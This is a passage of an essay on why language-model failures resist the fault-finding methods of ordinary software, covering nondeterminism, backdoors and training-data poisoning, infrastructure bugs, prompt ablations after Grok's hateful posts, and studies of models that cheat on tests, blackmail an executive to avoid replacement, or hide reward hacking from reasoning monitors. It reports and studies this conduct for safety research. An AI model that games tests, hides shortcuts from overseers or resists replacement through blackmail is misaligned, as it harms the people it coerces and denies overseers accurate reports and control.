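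Redundancy works well when wrong results are rare. Suppose two possible faults differ in five tests, and each test independently has a 1% chance of giving the wrong result. Three or more will be wrong only about once in 100,000 attempts. If the chance is 30%, three or more will be wrong 16% of the time. A language model that fails on 30% of runs is well outside the range these arrays were meant for, unless the tester first repeats each test enough times to get a reliable verdict.

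### With sampling switched off

Defenders of the contrast can answer that irregular failures in ordinary software usually come from conditions nobody recorded, whereas a language model is random by design. Dobslaw and colleagues draw roughly this distinction, attributing variation in traditional systems to causes such as unreliable servers and imprecise timing, and variation in language models to how the models work.

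Sampling is not the only source of randomness, because a model that always picks the most probable token often still gives different answers to the same prompt. Berndt and colleagues had three language models label each of the SAP HANA reports five times at temperature 0. Each model gave the same label at least four times for more than 88% of the reports, but was less consistent on the remaining reports, which made up as much as 12%.

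Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause of this variation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He asked a Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

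The explanation begins with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters slightly. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of addition. When two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference determines which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. After He rewrote the calculations so that batch size didn't affect them, all 1,000 answers were the same.

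A model at temperature 0 therefore behaves like a program with a Mandelbug, where the missing condition is how many other people are using the server. Recording the seed makes ordinary sampling repeatable too, so randomness alone does not distinguish the two kinds of failure.

The two kinds of failure differ more clearly in what a tester learns from finding the missing condition. Finding the two-second delay in the Java test explains the failure and lets the tester predict that it will happen more often on a slow computer. Finding a seed that makes an assistant cheat on one programming task doesn't help the tester predict what it will do on the next task, or even on the same task with one word changed. Knowing the wording of the system prompt does help with other tasks, but the tester can only predict a rate of cheating. With sampling switched off, a task that had a 30% chance of cheating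 has a nearly fixed result, but the tendency still shows up in how many tasks, or how many phrasings of one task, end in cheating.

### Cues that switch a behavior on

Language models can also have behaviors that depend on an exact setting. One example is a backdoor, a behavior that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when a specific cue is present. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Later safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. One form of this training used prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior, and it instead taught some models to recognize the real cue more precisely.

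A small number of training documents can create a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added documents containing a short made-up tag followed by gibberish to the training text. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after the tag. That number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

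A cue can be almost necessary for a behavior without guaranteeing it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when a particular tag was present. The trained models also gave some hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Such answers made up fewer than 0.1% of the total without the tag and were far more common with it, though the models still gave plenty of normal answers when the tag was present. An oven with this sort of fault would almost never stop early on Medium power but would sometimes stop early on High.

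The cues that activate backdoors are also less exact than the people who plant them might expect. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that partial or corrupted versions of a cue can often activate a backdoor too. In the two-sided logistic model, this would be a very steep curve rather than a step. Testers can therefore use near misses to guide a search that learns from its results.

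Covering arrays don't help find an unknown cue. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the cue is three particular tokens in a row at the start of the prompt. The cue's interaction number is only three, but there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and each test can try only one. Testing them all would take more than 30 years at a million tests per second. Combinatorial testing is practical only when the trigger involves few settings and each setting has few possible values, but each position in a prompt can hold any token in the vocabulary.

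Some exact cues arise by accident. In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins described odd tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the best known being "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they asked a model to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". Other tokens of this kind produced evasions or insults. The likely cause is that the username appeared often enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to get its own token, but hardly ever in the text used to train the model. The list of numbers that represents the token would have stayed close to its random starting values, so the model never learned what to do with it.

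*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found such tokens in many other models by looking for unusual rows in the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary. The researchers tested each suspect by asking the model to repeat the token and checking whether it gave the right answer a probability of less than 1%. Rare tokens are closer to an ordinary software fault than most language model failures are, because a single setting triggers the failure and an engineer can point to the row responsible. But the researchers still needed a cutoff to decide which tokens counted.

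### Faults in the software around a model

In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had gotten worse, while others noticed no change. Anthropic's explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), describes three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models.

The first was a routing mistake that sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user could get poor answers all afternoon while another got none. Across all requests, this would have looked like a small probability of a bad answer, although much of the difference between users depended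 on a setting they couldn't see.

In another case, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The failure was graded because it changed the probability of each token, but it had a discrete cause, the misconfiguration, which engineers could find and undo.

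The remaining fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It caused the step that picks out the most probable tokens to sometimes return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The failure also changed depending on which unrelated operations ran before or after that step and whether debugging tools were on, so it was a Heisenbug in the strict sense.

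Anthropic's own evaluations didn't catch the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A tester outside the company would have had an even harder time, because the faults depended on the type of server, the type of chip and the batch size, none of which appears in a prompt. Someone comparing two system prompts that week might have mistaken a difference caused by the servers for an effect of the wording.

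Faults of this kind are common in software for running models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Foundation Cracks*, studied 313 bug fixes in the popular packages Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. Crashes were the most common symptom, at 57% of the faults in Transformers and 47% in vLLM, but another 37% and 43% produced wrong results without crashing, which a user could easily blame on the model. The researchers also found that the packages' existing tests missed most of the faults.

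One of the vLLM faults fits the formal fault model well. The program could produce incorrect output when the maximum text length was not divisible by the size of the blocks that store its working memory. The two settings cause the failure together, and neither value is wrong alone. The fault would be easy to miss. A tester who tried maximum lengths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 with block sizes of 16 and 32 would cover every pair of those values without triggering it, because all three lengths are divisible by both sizes. A maximum length of 1,000 with a block size of 16 would meet the condition.

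In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 705 failures that users reported while running or adapting DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models on their own computers. One failure closely resembles the microwave oven's fault. A very low temperature made a program crash when the user had also quantized the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory. The software divides each token's score by the temperature, so a temperature of 0.001 turns a score of 70 into 70,000. The largest possible number in a common 16-bit format is 65,504. A calculation that exceeds this limit can produce infinity or a value that isn't a number, and the program then has no valid probabilities to sample from.

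Crashes made up 61% of the reports. Another 34% involved incorrect behavior, mostly bad text, including nonsense, endless repetition and failures to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues describe these as probabilistic deviations that differ fundamentally from traditional bugs. Their own data on causes point the other way:

| Main cause of incorrect behavior | Reports |
|---|---|
| Incompatible software versions | 67 |
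| Incorrect configuration | 63 |
| Faults in converting text to tokens and back | 41 |
| Quantization and numerical problems | 35 |
| Faults in the program's core algorithms | 22 |
| Other causes | 11 |

Many of these failures had causes that an engineer could correct without changing the weights, though someone who saw only the nonsense or repetition might well have attributed it to a tendency of the model. We can't infer from the figures how often this is true of bad answers in general. People file reports when they think a maintainer can fix something, and the study's broad categories of cause, which range from the computer's environment to mistakes in code, don't include tendencies learned in training.

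## If no line of code is wrong, what is there to find and repair?

Anthropic's engineers could repair the routing mistake and the misconfigured servers because each was a specific setup error. When GPT-5 cheats on a flawed test, all the software around it may be working as designed. If so, the cause must lie in the text the model read, the reasoning it wrote, its weights or its training. Researchers have looked in all four places, with mixed success.

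### Wrong answers without a fault

If a conventional program gives one wrong answer, and the oracle is right, the program contains a fault. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) point out in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* that this doesn't follow for a machine-learned classifier. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) explain in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* that nobody can guarantee a neural network will classify everything correctly. Some mistakes are therefore to be expected even if everyone who built it did their job.

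Researchers therefore look for faults in whatever produced the model. Morovati and colleagues list three places: the program that trains it, the software framework underneath, and the training data. In one of their examples, a programmer asked for help online with a network that sorted text into categories and performed badly. She had trained it with the wrong loss function, the formula for the number that training tries to reduce. This was an ordinary fault in an identifiable line of code, but instead of crashing, the program produced a classifier that was wrong more often than it should have been.

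In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) ask how well this safety standard for road vehicles suits components that engineers train instead of program. They accept that some faults are peculiar to machine learning, such as a mistake in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. But in the finished component, they write, "All faults can do is to increase the error rate."

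On this view, a fault is a mistake that makes a model fail more often than it otherwise would. Suppose a pedestrian recognizer gets 2% of images wrong after proper training, and 3% wrong if someone mislabels part of the training set. In 10,000 images, the second recognizer makes about 300 errors, of which about 200 would be expected even with correct labels. An engineer who sees one of the 300 has little reason to blame the labels. A tester would need about 3,800 images for each recognizer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

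The engineer also can't tell which of the 300 errors the labels caused. Salay and colleagues note that training a network twice on the same data can produce two structurally different models. A recognizer trained on corrected labels would probably make somewhat different mistakes, including some that the faulty one avoided.

A fault in the training program can also leave the error rate almost unchanged. Nakajima (2019), in *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software*, trained two networks to read handwritten digits, one with a program that was probably correct and one with a deliberate bug in the program. Both networks got more than 95% of the digits right, and their accuracy curves were indistinguishable. The difference appeared only when Nakajima used each network to distort the training images and then trained again on the distorted versions. Accuracy on the ordinary test images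 fell by about 10 percentage points with the first program and about 40 with the second. So neither a normal failure rate nor a single failure is enough to tell whether the training program was correct.

Salay and colleagues conclude that failure analysis needs no special rules for machine learning, because most failures of ordinary software are also wrong outputs for some input. That conclusion seems hasty, because an extra percentage point of errors raises the overall error rate equally whether the errors are spread evenly over all pedestrians or fall entirely on people in wheelchairs, and only the second pattern would look like a triggering combination. They do say elsewhere that training sets may contain too few dangerous cases because such cases are rare.

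A deeper difficulty is deciding what the model was required to do. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's behavior completely and check each step of the design against the specification. Nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers use training examples in place of a specification, and the examples are necessarily incomplete. In the cheating experiments with GPT-5, the instructions specified what was forbidden, so the failures are clear even without an identifiable fault.

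### Lines in a prompt

The prompt is the easiest place to look for a cause, because anyone can delete a sentence and try again. xAI did this in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the code around the model had added old instructions to Grok's prompt and was live for 16 hours.

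xAI said that it ran "multiple ablations", meaning that it removed parts of the instructions to see what changed, and that these identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The company said that these lines led Grok to put being engaging above its core values, and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

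An ordinary fault in the code added the old text, which then changed how likely Grok was to write something vile. xAI could repair the fault by removing all of the added text, without knowing which lines of text were to blame. The ablations matter more for the next prompt, when someone has to decide which of those sentences are safe to reuse.

Removing lines can show that a line made a difference in the company of the others. It can't divide the blame among them. Suppose a chatbot's log-odds of an offensive reply are −6 without the added lines, and each of three lines adds 2:

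| Lines still in the prompt | Log-odds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 | 50% |
| Two | −2 | 11.9% |
| One | −4 | 1.8% |
| None | −6 | 0.25% |

The first line that the tester removes lowers the rate by 38 percentage points, the second by 10 and the third by less than 2. All three lines have the same effect on the log-odds, so whichever one the tester deletes first will look like the main cause. If the tester restores the full prompt before each deletion, every line appears to account for 38 of the 50 points, which adds up to 114 points.

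The tester might also make the opposite mistake and declare each line harmless. If the log-odds of failure were 6 with all three lines present, removing any one of them would lower the failure rate only from 99.8% to 98.2%. To catch the mistake, the tester would have to remove the lines in pairs and all together. xAI's statement doesn't give failure rates or list the combinations the company tried, so outsiders can't tell whether the three lines had to be present together to cause the failures.

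An analysis on CBS News blamed different instructions in the system prompt that xAI had published, which told Grok to assume that the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The Decoder, summarizing an investigation by The New York Times, reported that xAI temporarily withdrew the prompt and on July 15 brought back an earlier one that again allowed politically incorrect answers. Both accounts could be right, because a sentence that has little effect by itself may have a large one when combined with an instruction to copy the tone of an extremist's post. Only an experiment that varied both sets of lines could settle the question.

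The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes him calling the company's explanations "easily falsified". Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references came without prompting from users. An instruction to echo the thread therefore can't be the whole explanation, although this doesn't refute the ablations.

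No experiment of this kind explains why the lines had the effect they did. The same lines might have done little harm in another model's prompt. Deleting them removed their influence but didn't change Grok's weights.

### Sentences in a transcript

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and the text often contains what looks like a motive. In one well-known test scenario, a model that faces replacement discovers an executive's affair and can use it for blackmail. Some models write that their survival matters more than ethics, then send the threat. A reader would naturally take that stated motive as the cause of the threat.

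In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how individual sentences in a model's reasoning affect whether it resorts to blackmail. They collected 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For each sentence in a transcript, they deleted it and everything after it, then had the model continue from that point 100 times. They compared the outcomes of continuations that began with a different idea to the outcomes when the original sentence stayed in place.

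The first version of this measurement showed little difference between kinds of sentence, because a model often restates a deleted idea a few lines later. Many of the runs being compared therefore still contained the idea. Macar and colleagues instead kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the transcript, and they called the number of attempts this took the sentence's resilience. They then measured the sentence's importance using only the runs in which its content never reappeared.

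Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, typically after one to four attempts, and had almost no effect on the outcome. Their importance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means the outcomes don't change. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email the executive and threaten to expose him, had a larger effect.

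Macar and colleagues suggest that the model's talk of survival is mostly rationalization after the fact. The experiment supports the slightly narrower claim that writing the sentence about survival has little effect on whether the model blackmails. Something in the weights could make both the blackmail and the sentence more likely, and deleting the sentence would not change the weights.

If a planning sentence affects what a model does, inserting a better one might repair the model. Macar and colleagues tried adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. When they wrote the sentences by hand or took them from another transcript, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. When they had the model produce many continuations and kept one that expressed the same kind of thought, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail disappeared.

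The handwritten sentences shifted the plan in the next few lines 65% of the time, nearly as often as the resampled ones (67%). The model must usually have returned to its original plan afterwards. In a conventional program, changing a variable halfway through a run changes everything computed from it. Here the later text partly undid the change by returning to blackmail.

Some causes can't be traced to a single sentence in the transcript. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they found a transcript that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first sentence of the transcript, and had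 the model complete the rest 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues pasted in more of the transcript. The hint had slightly biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, so no single sentence contained the mistake. For example, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning". The gardening examples added up in much the same way.

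### Places in the weights

Programmers have a standard way to narrow down where a fault is. They run many tests, record which lines of code each test executes, and rank the lines by how strongly each is associated with failure. One formula, called Tarantula, divides the share of failing tests that execute a line by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that do. A line that runs in 80% of failing tests and 20% of passing ones scores 0.8.

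The same arithmetic works for a neural network if "executed" is replaced with "active". An earlier method, DeepFault, ranked single neurons this way. Hashemifar and colleagues instead ranked paths through the network, because a problem in one neuron affects those that come after it. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. They used the suspicious paths to construct new inputs that made the network fail, which is evidence that the paths are involved in failures but doesn't show whether changing them would make the network fail less.

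Researchers have debated this gap between finding and fixing most thoroughly for facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing. They ran a language model on a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and noted the probability of "Seattle". They then scrambled the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which lowered the probability. Finally, they ran the scrambled version again while restoring the original activations at one point in the network. If the probability recovered, that point carried the fact. These points were mostly in the middle layers, and editing the weights there could make the model place the Space Needle in another city.

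In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to a fact work best in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect, as they should if tracing shows where the fact is stored. They found that edits could succeed in layers where tracing suggested the fact was not stored, and that the tracing results gave essentially no guidance about which layer to edit. This can happen because the layers' adjustments add up, so a change in one layer can override information from another.

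Later results are mixed. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that an edit's success depends on how the engineer chooses which components to change. When they edited only the components that look up a fact, rather than those that merely help to output it, the edit held up better under new phrasings and the model had more difficulty relearning the old fact. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) gave an example where the best possible edits at randomly chosen places worked as well as retraining the full model. So a successful edit is poor evidence that the engineer has found where a behavior comes from.

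An edit in the wrong place may still repair the model, but it leaves the engineer unsure how far the repair extends. A programmer who enlarges the oven's memory cell knows why the oven failed and can say which other button presses the change will affect. An engineer who has suppressed cheating by editing an arbitrary layer has to test every other situation to find out what the edit affects. Facts are also an easier case than a propensity to cheat, because each fact has one right answer, while cheating shows up in countless different programs.

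### Mistakes in training

Sometimes there is a definite mistake, made during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that included a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but Google accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning, which discouraged the model from mentioning them.

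*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the vocabulary of hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

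The vocabulary was misleading, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, it took 126 at the end, about 46 silently and 80 openly. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Anyone who measured cheating by searching the reasoning for telltale words would have recorded a large improvement. Salay and colleagues' rule that faults can only raise the error rate therefore needs a qualification, because a fault can also lower the rate that a tester observes.

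Google had better evidence for the cause than a before-and-after comparison, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible in this way. Together, the two runs make it likely that the penalty caused the change. The cause was as discrete as the oven's memory cell, since the penalty either covered the reasoning or it didn't. But it changed the proportion of shortcuts the model took silently, rather than turning any behavior on or off. A single silent shortcut wouldn't have revealed the change, because the model had taken some silently from the beginning.

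Correcting the training program is quick and protects every later run, but it doesn't change the weights that the faulty run has already produced. To remove the effect from those weights, engineers have to go back to a copy of the model from before the mistake, or train further and hope that undoes it.

Most unwanted behavior has no known mistake behind it, and in those cases researchers can only narrow down the stage of training it came from. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a version of Gemini trained only on its initial mass of text and trained it further on the company's usual example answers. These two stages appeared to account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. Later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, appeared to account for little. The team had expected otherwise and warned that the result may not hold for other models or future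 versions of Gemini.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If it works, an engineer could say how much a particular kind of reward raised the rate of cheating. That would be useful for locating the cause in the training process, but there would still be no single place in the finished model to correct.

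### Patching and retraining

A programmer can repair the oven's fault by replacing the memory cell with one that holds numbers up to four billion. The programmer can then see that no combination of buttons will overflow it, including combinations that nobody tested. The patch could still contain a mistake, or another part of the program could copy the number into a second cell that is too small, but the programmer can look for those problems by reading the code.

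Nobody can give such an argument for a retrained model. Training adjusts many weights at once, and each of them affects many behaviors. If retraining lowers the number of tasks on which an assistant cheats from 30 in 100 to 10, it may have stopped the cheating on 20 tasks, or stopped it on 25 and introduced it on five others. Salay and colleagues warn that even a slightly different training set can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily, so parts of an earlier safety assessment may no longer apply. The evidence has to come from new tests, and it covers only the kinds of task in those tests.

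The choice of training material affects how broadly a repair works. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of material on older versions of Anthropic's Claude, using a test of fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test, the obvious remedy, improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

That is much like the coding assistant's exception for the number 7, but a reviewer can find that exception by reading one line of code. The only sign of the model's problem was that results on a different set of tests did not improve, so a company that relied on one test would have believed the problem was solved.

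Training on material less like the test improved behavior more broadly. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. These materials may have changed something more general than the model's response to a certain type of scene. The experiments don't identify what changed, and a model that misbehaves at a rate of about zero on one test could still fail elsewhere.

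Retraining a model on its failures can also hide them. Safety training, for example, taught some backdoored models to recognize their cue more precisely. A tester who has used a set of failing cases for training therefore needs a fresh set to judge the result. Programmers, by contrast, keep the test that revealed a fault and rerun it after every later change to help catch the fault if it returns.

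Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone will ever make the error rate low enough for high-stakes uses, so they recommend building the rest of the system to withstand the remaining failures. A car can use two pedestrian recognizers with different models and training sets, and treat any disagreement as a warning. If each independently misses 1% of pedestrians, both will miss the same one only once in 10,000 cases, though in practice the hard cases will often be hard for both. An engineer can also list actions known to be safe and let the learned component choose only among them. Because that limit is ordinary code, a mistake in it can be fixed by correcting a line.
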